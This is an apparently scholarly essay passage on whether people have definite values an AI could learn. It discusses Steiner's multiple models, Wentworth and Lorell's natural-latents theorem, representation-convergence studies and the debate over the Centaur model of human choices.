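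Beck (2022), in *The econ within or the econ above*, defines a person's purified preferences as those of an alternative version of the person whose attitudes fit together and otherwise differ as little as possible from the real ones. The woman in Hausman's example intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit, and intends to eat cake. Replacing the intention to eat cake would make her consistent, but so would dropping the intention to stay healthy, and someone has to judge which change is smaller. Beck concedes that several versions of a person may be equally close to the real one. He argues that handling such ties requires some minimal claims about what is good for people, which would play much the same role as Lewis's principle of charity.

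### Several models of one person

In a series of posts about Goodhart's law, Steiner drew the more radical conclusion that people have no true values for an AI to approximate. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want once somebody optimises it. For example, if schools do whatever raises scores on a test with 100 questions, pupils will learn 100 answers and not much else. People working on value learning usually assume that a person does have true values, and take the law to mean that an AI will learn an approximation of those values and pursue it until doing so no longer serves them.

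When Steiner says "I like dancing", he is using a model of himself in which a day consists of activities, such as dancing, playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says "I like tasting sugar", he is using a different model, made up of momentary sensations. The two models coexist easily in everyday life. But if an AI could supply him with sugar forever, staying at home and eating it continually might look excellent under the model of sensations, though it would be terrible under the model of activities. Steiner finds it obvious that he shouldn't live like that, but he doesn't conclude that the model of activities is the true one. He also doesn't want the AI to use the most detailed model available, since that might imply that he wanted whatever he did.

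It matters in practice whether one of the models is true. Suppose an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them give a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and the last gives it 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one model were true and each were equally likely to be the one, the expected score would be

(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8,

and the AI should serve the strange meal in preference to any ordinary one. Steiner would rather it gave more weight to the low scores and kept away from situations where models that normally agree start to diverge. He thinks this caution makes no sense if we are simply unsure which model is true. The calculation also assumes that a point on one model is worth the same as a point on another, and Steiner regards comparing preferences across models as an open problem.

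He therefore restates Goodhart's law without true values. He replaces the approximation with one model of what a person wants, and the true values with other reasonable models, especially the ones people find obvious when they talk about their wants. An AI goes wrong in Goodhart's way when it follows one model into situations where the other models conflict with it. Designers can check for this by comparing the model with the others, whereas they couldn't compare it with true values that nobody has access to.

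Similarly, Lewis (1983) wrote in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that if several ways of interpreting people tie for best but conflict over Karl, the person being interpreted, then Karl's desires are indeterminate to that extent. One option he offered was to ascribe to Karl only the desires included in all of those interpretations.

A reader objected that Steiner had shown only that the right values would be hard to find, not that they don't exist. That seems fair. Steiner answered that he was mainly criticizing the habit of assuming that people have a utility function that an AI can be scored against. His proposal also relies heavily on the word "reasonable". He wants to use people's own preferences about how an AI should model them to determine which models count, and he accepts that this is circular, because the AI has to model people to learn those preferences.

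Another difficulty is that an AI may not be able to stay in situations where the models agree, since new technology makes the future unlike the past. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that little is lost by avoiding the strangest situations. He thinks the idea of human preferences breaks down in them, and he doesn't think they contain a wonderful world that we can't describe.

Steiner's observation that folk psychology has changed over history also applies to Lewis, who defined desire through common sense. If common sense changes, the correct description of Karl might change too. Ribbonfarm's *The Essence of Peopling* (2015) gives a possible example from the psychologist Philippe Rochat, who holds that people before the 17th century thought of consciousness as something shared, and that Descartes turned it into a private state that each person examines alone.

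This is a change in philosophical theory, and it doesn't show that people in 1500 predicted their neighbours any differently. The idea that thirsty people look for water is presumably much older than Descartes. But people in different periods could agree on that and still disagree about whether a craving is one of a person's desires or something that happens to them.

### What a complete account of the brain would add

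Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, told Steiner that nearly everything in the posts has a close counterpart that doesn't use the word "model". In that version, a person has many preferences, and they don't always agree, especially in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes's example was the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save several people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one. The bystander's preference for saving lives conflicts with his preference against killing people. Put this way, the conflict is between two things in his head, not between two descriptions of him. What those preferences are and how they interact are questions of fact that neuroscience can investigate, whether or not anyone is trying to model what he wants.

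Steiner accepted the rewording but doubted that the parallel was close. He said people who think of the mind as a set of "subagents" usually imagine a couple of dozen mostly distinct parts, whereas he was thinking of something like 10,000 overlapping models. A thermostat can also be described in several ways, and those descriptions don't bargain with each other inside it. Byrnes replied that Steiner had missed his point, which was that Steiner was thinking about how an AI will model what a person wants, while Byrnes was thinking about the machinery that produces human intelligence and motivation.

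Facts about how the brain works could count against some descriptions. Suppose neuroscientists found that two processes compete whenever the smoker sees a cigarette, one responding to falling nicotine levels and the other to thoughts of illness. A description in which the smoker simply likes smoking would then be incomplete, however well it predicted the smoker's behavior. But as with the imagined craving circuit, someone might still have to decide which process expresses the smoker's values.

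In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. In 1983, Lewis had described almost the same function, which he called a scheme of interpretation. It assigns beliefs and desires to people based on their total physical state at a given moment. On his view, the best scheme is the one that conforms best to the common-sense principles across many people and times. Neuroscience would supply the function's input, but we would still need Lewis's principles to choose the function. He warned against adding specialised scientific findings to these principles, because we would then no longer be talking about desire in the ordinary sense.

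A small group of cells deep in the brain releases dopamine, which is necessary for normal voluntary action and also affects pleasure, attention and addiction. Some philosophers interpret its release as pleasure, and others as a sign of changes in how well a person's desires seem to be satisfied. More precise measurements of the same cells might not settle which interpretation is right.

Armstrong thinks that biases and preferences probably share a lot of machinery in the brain, much as the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. He has also argued that anchoring is formally very close to a preference of taste. If he is right, a complete wiring diagram of the brain might contain no boundary between biases and preferences.

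There may still be facts about what people want. Lewis believed that the physical facts determine Karl's desires as far as anything does, and that they could even determine when a part is malfunctioning. In one model of calculator, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. Lewis argued that a defective calculator in that state is also storing the number, even though the state no longer does its usual job there, because the state stores that number in calculators of this kind. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in a state that amounts to desiring fame in most people, even if the best description of Karl alone would not include that desire.

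An AI could use this idea to identify some errors, but it would first need to know which kind a person belongs to. The smoker's pull towards cigarettes is unusual among people in general but normal among smokers. Lewis accepted that if the choice of kind is unclear and it changes the answer, what the person wants is to that extent indeterminate.

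## When two accurate predictors must share a concept

Even if a person has no single set of true values, accurate predictors of people might converge on much the same concept of what people want, just as anyone who predicts forests well seems to end up with a concept of a tree. That would undermine Steiner's argument, because an expressive model could not in practice predict people well while leaving their values out. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has made the best-known case for this kind of convergence. He began with an informal argument about neural networks and later, with David Lorell, proved a theorem about when two predictors must share a concept.

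### Trees inside neural networks

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth grants much of what Steiner feared. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people contains their values just as the people do, since it predicts everything their values lead them to do. But nobody could use those values without knowing which features of the simulation to look at and how to combine them. Wentworth calls this specification the embedding. Predictive accuracy doesn't supply it, so finding the values in a model is harder than getting them into it.

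A simulation of the molecules in a forest likewise has no part that stands for a tree. Yet researchers often find a single artificial neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees inside neural networks trained only for prediction. They find this across networks with different designs and training data, so the cause can't be something peculiar to one network.

Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The position of each cell in a tree and the exact pattern of its bark have almost no effect on anything a mile away, because the random motion of the air in between drowns out their effects. The remaining information is a much shorter description that also applies to other trees. A molecular simulation doesn't need this summary because it tracks every detail.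 A real network doesn't have the capacity to do that, so Wentworth expects it to rely on the summary.

Limited resources alone don't determine which shortcuts a predictor will take. If Wentworth is right, the physical world does much to determine them, because it destroys the same details for every observer. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divided the idea into three claims: many kinds of mind would converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people already use, and they come from information that is relevant at a distance.

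He supported the claim about people with a puzzle about how babies learn words. If each image is a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into apples and everything else. A learner who considered all the sortings equally likely would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one, but a baby needs one or two. So the baby must have picked out apples as a kind of thing before anyone supplies the word. This is good evidence that people share a strong preference for certain concepts. It is weaker evidence that the preference comes from the world, since babies also share a brain design.

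Human values seem an unlikely natural abstraction because evolution produced them as a jumble of rules of thumb. Wentworth replied that a tree is a jumble too, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He thought "human" was one as well, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. One part of the summary of a tree describes how it branches, and one part of the summary of a human might describe what the human values.

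He put the chance at about 70% that neural networks and many other systems trained for predictive power would end up with a simple embedding of human values. The largest share of his doubt concerned how to think about properties of natural abstractions, and another large share came from the possibility that natural abstraction is the wrong way to look at the matter. Even if the embedding existed, he wasn't confident that anyone would recognise it, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object a person's values are. (For the whole route to a well-behaved AI, which also requires further training on data about what people want, his estimate was only about 10%.)

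### What people value and how much they value it

Wentworth later said that almost everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between human values and their *inputs*, the things people care about. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about things like trees, cars and other people, and not about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less confident about the values themselves, mainly because values differ more between cultures than ideas of what counts as a tree do. He said that the 70% had been for the inputs, and he raised it to at least 85%. The distinction was easy to miss because the essay gives the 70% for an embedding of "human values".

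To learn what people value, an AI certainly needs some equivalent of their everyday concepts, because those are the inputs to human values. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, argues this from the fact that people cared about their friends and about handsome trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Having those concepts also makes the search for human values much smaller, because, as Wentworth told AXRP, the system no longer has to consider every possible way of valuing arrangements of quantum fields.

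But sharing these inputs doesn't resolve the cases that have caused trouble so far. An AI might have the same concepts of cigarettes, lungs, money and illness as humans do, and still not know whether a smoker likes smoking or wants to quit but has a strong craving. Both explanations use the same concepts but differ over how much the smoker cares about each thing, which is the part Wentworth was less sure about.

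### A theorem about shared concepts

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) replaced the informal idea of information far away with exact conditions. They start from the problem Quine made famous, that two theories can make all the same predictions and have nothing else in common. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might see in two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains what they see with a latent variable, and the two variables may be completely different. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

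Their answer uses two properties that a latent variable Λ can have. Λ *mediates* between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if it accounts for everything that either part reveals about the other. In symbols,

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ),

so for someone who already knows Λ, seeing *X*₁ is no help in predicting *X*₂. Λ is *redundant* if it can be read off each part alone, which means that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

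Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent.

The main theorem is that a mediating variable always determines a redundant one. Suppose Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant. Once Bob's variable is fixed, the two parts of the world are independent, so nothing calculated from *X*₁ gives any information about anything calculated from *X*₂. But Alice's variable can be calculated from either *X*₁ or *X*₂, with the same result, so it gives no information about itself. That is possible only if it is constant, so Alice's variable has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

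If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any mediating variable Bob might use. No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, because it mediates trivially: once we know *X*₁, *X*₂ adds no information about it. Alice's variable would then have to be readable from *X*₁ alone to be a function of his. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her variable must be readable from *X*₂ alone too. That makes it redundant, and since Wentworth and Lorell also require it to mediate, it is a natural latent. If both observers use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

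### Coins and gases

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem allows for small errors. Suppose Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, writes down which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is nearly redundant, since the two batches usually agree on it.

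Wentworth and Lorell found that someone who has seen only one batch is on average 0.058 bits uncertain about the majority side in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These make up roughly 6% of the possibilities, and their majority could easily go either way. The redundancy error counts twice in the theorem, so the bias must determine the majority side to within about 0.12 bits. Anyone who models the coin by its bias therefore also has nearly all the information needed to determine the majority side, even if they have never thought about it.

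The majority side is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time have the same majority side, so someone who knows only the majority can still learn a lot about one batch from the other. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, because it mediates and either batch gives a good estimate of it. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with a die and suppose that Bob has learned to predict its rolls with a large neural network. If a researcher finds activity in the network that mediates between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, that activity must approximately encode the die's bias, however messy the network looks.

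Temperature is their standard physical example. When a gas has settled down in a sealed container, a thermometer in any corner gives the same reading, so temperature is redundant across the different regions. Temperature also mediates between the regions, because once we know it, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one corner gives us practically no information about those in another. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual account of his research, explains that every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. After a short time, no observer, human or superintelligent, can predict more about their motion than follows from the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the container.

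Many pairs of things have no interesting natural latent. The heights of fathers and sons, for example, are only loosely related. Only trivial quantities can be determined with near certainty from a father's height alone and also from his son's alone, and those don't explain why tall fathers tend to have tall sons. Wentworth and Lorell prove that an exact natural latent exists only if the two parts of the world satisfy some strict constraint, such as having the same temperature, and are otherwise independent.

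Everyday concepts seem to be more complicated than temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expected "car" and "tree" to be structures built from several natural latents, each with its own conditions, but they had not worked out those structures. According to *The Plan*, the theory may identify which variables belong in a high-level description of a system, but it reveals little about the laws that connect them. This gap matters especially for value learning because, in a description of a person, the law that connects wants to actions is the planner.

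### Two stretches of one person's behaviour

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorem to a single person's values, but we can try to. Let *X*₁ be everything a smoker does in the spring and *X*₂ everything she does in the autumn. If her values are a natural latent over the two, every accurate model of her that has a mediating variable must contain her values.

In the simple model, she smokes on 80% of the occasions when a cigarette is on offer. As with Carol's coin, the 80% can be estimated from either the spring or the autumn record, and once it is known, the spring record doesn't help further in predicting the autumn. The 80% is therefore an approximate natural latent. So is the sum *d* + *b* = 1.39 that produces it, where *d* is how much more she values smoking than abstaining and *b* is the push from her craving. Any two accurate models must share this sum, but the theorem doesn't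 require them to agree about *d*.

One problem with *d* is that it doesn't mediate between her behaviour in the spring and in the autumn. Even if we knew that she wants to quit and that *d* is −2, her behaviour in the spring would still help us predict the autumn, because it would tell us how strong her craving is. Other things that last from spring to autumn cause the same problem. Someone who loses at chess all spring will probably lose in the autumn too, however much he wants to win, because he is still bad at chess. Habits and biases also persist. In a gas, collisions soon wipe out nearly everything but the energy, but people have memories, and much besides their values lasts from one season to the next. A variable that mediates between two stretches of behaviour would have to include all of it.

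Redundancy is no easier to satisfy, because a short stretch of behaviour may not reveal a person's values. A man who would give up his career to look after a sick parent may show no sign of it while his parents are well. Longer stretches would reveal more, but they also allow more time for his values to change, and if his values change, the early and late stretches no longer reveal the same ones.

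More varied data might help, because the smoker's wish to quit and her craving could leave different traces in it. She may buy nicotine patches, avoid the shop that sells her brand and tell her sister that she wants to quit. *The Plan* describes how natural-latent conditions can sometimes divide a summary into parts, for example an electronic circuit into wires and transistors, by finding parts that are natural over different pieces of the system. Researchers could look for a part of the smoker that shows up in her plans and promises in both seasons but has little effect when somebody offers her a cigarette. This looks like the most promising way to apply the theory to values, and it would pick out something close to what people ordinarily mean by wanting to quit.

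Finding a shared variable would still not settle what an AI should do with it. The theorem treats two variables as equivalent if each determines the other. A reward function and its negative determine each other, so if one is a natural latent, so is the other. The theorem therefore does not help exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations, in which a person wants the opposite of what we think but acts against those wants. It also does not identify whether a shared variable represents a want, a habit or a weakness.

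A translation can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Alice's variable may be an extremely complicated function of Bob's. If Bob simulates every atom in the smoker's body, the theorem is satisfied, because the positions of the atoms determine the temperature of her skin and anything else that Alice might read off both stretches. But working out how they determine it is again the problem of the missing embedding. Wentworth conceded to AXRP that a system could encrypt all its inputs, keep what looks like noise in the middle, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally. He concluded that if systems share an intelligible structure, something other than optimal behaviour must explain it, such as training's tendency to find solutions that still work when the data or the settings change slightly.

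### Values as an explanation of rewards

The right place to look for a person's values may be their reward signals, not their behaviour. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell think the brain treats its own reward signals as evidence about what the person values. On their view, a person's values are whatever consistent valuation best explains those signals, rather than what the person chooses or claims to want. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but anyone who tried to predict the text of the books without a character like him in mind would do badly. In the same sense, values are real if a person's reward signals are much harder to predict without them.

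This account distinguishes between changes that can look alike in a record of behaviour. If parenthood alters what a person finds rewarding, the person's values have changed. If someone who thought he wanted power finds that he hates trampling on others to get it, and would always have hated it, he has only learned what his values were. The rush from a drug is like half a television screen suddenly turning blue, which the viewer takes as a sign that the set is broken, not that the programme has changed.

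The smoker's craving might then count as a fault in the signal. One reader objected that some people will happily say they like a drug and value taking it. The reader thinks a person treats the rush as an intrusion if she finds the thought of being someone who takes the drug unpleasant, and as her own desire if she finds that thought pleasant. If so, whether the craving is a fault depends on her attitude to herself, and we may not be able to tell from the pattern of rewards alone.

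Wentworth and Lorell's proposal assumes that some consistent valuation gives a compact account of a person's reward signals. They admit that this is an empirical claim and could be false. If it is false, then on their view a sceptic who says there is nothing to estimate is right. Even if the claim is true, predictive training on ordinary records might not recover that valuation, because the records contain what people did and said but not the reward signals in their brains.

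### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, thinks that values are a particularly bad candidate for a shared concept. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the idea of natural abstractions. Yudkowsky gave a more specific view in his 2024 reply. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of the electron inside an AI, since electrons are part of the environment and the concept helps predict it. He expected AI and human concepts to match less well when they are about possible actions, and least well when they are what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of whoever uses them.

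His example was "easy to understand". How easy an explanation is depends on how much effort a human brain needs to follow it, though people may think of ease as a property of the explanation itself. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might sort problems by which of seven methods solves them, and have no general notion of easiness. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective too, since many of them concern people's own experiences, such as pain and delight, or their control over their own futures. By contrast, somebody could describe the goal of a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the world almost without mentioning the robot.

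Wentworth agreed that an AI would not apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do. But he thought, without being confident, that "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. The AI needn't share the human feeling of effort to have a concept of what humans find hard, just as somebody studying an alien species could presumably learn what the aliens find difficult or desirable. He added that he mainly wanted strong AI for science and engineering, which hardly require reflective concepts. That may be a good reason for him not to worry, but it doesn't help anyone who wants an AI to learn human values.

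Another participant in the discussion argued more directly for convergence. Human values and human behaviour both depend on what goes on inside humans, and anything that predicts people has to represent whatever inside them drives their behaviour. Modelling people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to do this. A sceptic answered that the goals people pursue are often very different from the values they profess. The reply was that a good predictor would represent the professed values too, because people use them to understand themselves, and this affects what they say and do. Knowing what people are trying and failing to live up to helps to predict them, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps to predict students' mistakes.

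This reply seems right, and it weakens Yudkowsky's objection considerably, because a concept can depend on human internals and still be useful to every predictor of humans. But Steiner's hope requires a single concept, and the predictor now has at least two. It represents the smoker's pull towards cigarettes, which predicts her behaviour at parties, and her wish to quit, which predicts what she tells her sister. Both make its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't show which one an AI should act on.

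A reader of *The Plan* raised another objection that the reply doesn't answer. How people's values would develop with more wisdom and thought seems to depend on how human minds are built. Training a model to predict what people do this year does little to make it represent the values they would hold after centuries of reflection. If "human values" means those eventual values, an AI could predict people extremely well without ever forming the concept.

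### Do neural networks converge in practice?

Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite it as evidence that minds tend to converge on the same concepts.

Huh's team used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, although nobody had trained the two kinds of model to agree.

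*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence for convergence was an artefact of model size. Several common measures give higher scores to models that use more numbers to represent each item, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all layers, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to compare. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one popular measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure based on nearest neighbours.

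Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then asked how fine-grained the agreement about neighbours is. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain few cars, so two models can agree on the neighbours of a car photograph for lack of alternatives. With the original 1,024 pairs, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million items, they shared 0.8%. The vision model's neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's was a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't fully explain the drop.

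Vision and language models still agreed on broad categories as the collection grew. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between the models hardly changed with the collection's size. But longer and more detailed captions didn't close the gap in finer distinctions, and the most recent language models matched vision models less well than the 2024 trend predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests.

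The newest test, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), looks at relations across the whole collection. It links all the items in each model's representation into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then checks which links two models share. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for size, so the convergence isn't limited to close neighbours. When the test also required the models to agree on each link's length, the match became much weaker and the trend with capability flattened.

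So models do converge, but mainly on which things belong together and much less on exact distances or fine distinctions. That fits Wentworth's confidence about the inputs to human values. It is less encouraging for the values themselves, where a small difference in how much someone cares about two things can reverse what an AI should do. The experiments also compare models with each other, not with people. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis implies that if human brains share the common representation, whatever pushes models towards it should also make them more like brains. Even a close match would mostly concern how brains represent what people see and read about. To find out whether predictive training produces anything like a person's wants, researchers have to train models on what people choose.

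## What models trained on human choices have learned

The first large data set of human decisions for this purpose consisted of gambles, such as a choice between $1 for certain and an even chance of $2 or nothing. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that fairly generic machine-learning models outdid psychological theories in one competition to predict such choices, after training on only 210 pairs of gambles. But human choices are noisy, and flexible models usually need many of them. For *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues gathered over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems.

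A further study led by Joshua Peterson, published in *Science* in 2021, trained a deep neural network on about 13,000 of these problems. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, report that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also learned on its own the S-shaped curve that prospect theory uses for the value of money, on which each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. So training for accuracy can recover something psychologists already believed. But the curve only describes how money affects choices. The physician who fits prospect theory to an unconscious patient's answers would still have to decide which features of the fitted model are mistakes.

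Written explanations don't settle this either. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a language model to reason in writing about the same kind of gamble before predicting what people would choose. The model's reasoning cited three dozen psychological mechanisms, each in at least ten problems. They include variety seeking, which sounds like a want, and the gambling fallacy, which sounds like a mistake. They also include delay discounting, although the problems state only chances and amounts of money, with no delay. Evidently an explanation can help with prediction, or at least remain after training for it, without being true.

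### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, went from gambles to 160 psychology experiments, including memory tests, learning tasks and slot-machine games. They wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw, and each response and its outcome. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict only the responses, and named the resulting model Centaur. They kept the original network fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size.

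They held back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by its average −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the response the person made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of 64%), Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and a collection of established cognitive models scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised cognitive model in all but one of the experiments for which such a model existed.

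The comparison somewhat favors Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to one person at a time. Binz and colleagues instead fitted each cognitive model to all the training participants together, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from earlier responses in the session.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One retold a familiar game about spaceships as a story about magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the cognitive model (lower is better). Another had three slot machines, while the closest experiment in the training data had two. Centaur scored 0.42. The cognitive model, using parameters from the two-machine game, scored 0.98, which is not much better than guessing. The hardest test used logic questions based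 on the American law school admission test. Centaur scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92, but a score of 1.65 means it typically gave the answer a person chose a probability of only 19%, about the same as guessing among five answers.

Binz and colleagues then tested whether the activity inside Centaur could predict activity in the human brain. In one data set, 94 people each made 300 choices in a brain scanner. The researchers used Centaur's activity to predict the activity in each region of a person's brain, and it did better than Llama's. The variables of a conventional cognitive model did much worse. In a second data set, five people read 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's advantage over Llama was barely significant across all layers together and not significant in any single layer.

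Strikingly, training a network on key presses alone made its internal numbers better at predicting brain scans. But the method uses whatever combination of those thousands of numbers best predicts the scan. A better prediction shows that the network and the brain carry some of the same information, perhaps about recent choices and rewards, but it doesn't identify a part of either that represents what the person wants.

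### Hiding parts of the experiment

Critics suspected that Centaur was predicting people's habits and ignoring the tasks. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that it could beat specialised cognitive models even when the text described no task. In other experiments, Centaur did worse than those models when the researchers removed the participant's earlier choices.

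Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the text in three ways. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted, and again when it was given a false instruction to answer J every time. It beat them on two of the four when the text contained only the participant's sequence of choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand instructions, though it did predict better with the original text.

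The model's success when given only the choices is the most worrying of these results. People tend to repeat their choices or alternate between them, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without representing anything people believe or want, much like the two-line summary of the lottery player's habits. The other two results are less worrying. A record of which machine someone played and what it paid reveals a good deal about the game, even without instructions. The record that followed the false instruction showed that the participant was not pressing J every time, so a model could predict better by ignoring the instruction.

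Oh and Gobet repeated the test on more tasks and removed information in smaller steps. They trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 and examined eight of them closely on 27 experiments. Their measure was the share of what a model had learned that survived each change:

*R* = (ln *k* − altered score) / (ln *k* − original score).

Here *k* is the number of possible responses and ln *k* is the score for guessing at random, so *R* is 1 if the loss is zero and 0 if the model does no better than chance.

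| What the model could read | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The same layout, with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of what participants saw and won | −0.12 |
| The participant's choices, with a minimal list of permitted responses | −0.26 |

The models therefore needed data on what people had seen and what had happened to them, because earlier choices alone were not enough on average. Xie and Zhu's success with choices alone held up on the two sequential tasks they examined, but it was not typical.

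Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, 768 people judged which of three objects was the odd one out. The order of the trials carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the predictions. In another, 1,295 people chose between money now and money later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so shuffling should have changed the predictions, and it did.

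This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism. But a model that only lacked information could guess and score zero, so a score below zero means the model was confidently wrong. Some of the drop may therefore come from the strangeness of the altered text.

Removing the instructions lowered the models' scores only slightly, which matters more for value learning because the instructions state what people should aim for. The scores don't show whether the models worked out the aim from the rest of the text or predicted the responses without representing an aim.

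### Predicting a choice and making one

Namazova and colleagues objected to the scoring method, in which a model predicts one response at a time and sees the person's actual earlier responses. Suppose somebody plays the left slot machine 50 times and then the right one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" is wrong about only one of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch machines if it were generating the choices itself.

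They tested Centaur on artificial players whose mechanism they knew exactly. Each player kept a running value *V* for each of two machines, starting at 0.5, and after every play updated the value of the machine it had used:

*V* ← *V* + 0.5(*r* − *V*),

where *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A win on the first play would raise the value to 0.75, and a loss would lower it to 0.25. The players usually, but not always, chose the machine with the higher value. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 plays the two swapped.

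Centaur predicted the artificial players' choices better than Llama did. But when Namazova and colleagues had both models play the game themselves, Llama adapted to the swap more like the artificial players did. Centaur adapted only weakly on average. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it seemed to switch at random.

Centaur also failed to reproduce a well-known human pattern in a slot-machine task from its own training data. People explore more when they have six plays left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues had used the same task as evidence that Centaur behaves like people, because it earned about as many points as they did (54.1 against their 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two findings can both be true because the teams compared different statistics.

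*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) objects that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. These limits are part of the planner, and Centaur had not learned them, at least in these tests.

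Critics and defenders of Centaur disagree less than their papers' titles suggest about whether it explains anything. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model works as people do, and Orr and colleagues note that the same method could fit any behaviour, including non-human behaviour. Binz and colleagues expected hostility and answered in advance that Centaur had won the equivalent of 16 "cognitive decathlons", ten-experiment contests proposed by an earlier generation of psychologists. But they left the next step, turning Centaur into a theory of cognition, for later work. Oh and Gobet defend such models against the charge of using shortcuts, but say that the models offer no mechanism at all. They recommend using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see how far a theory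 falls short.

### A model that predicts orbits

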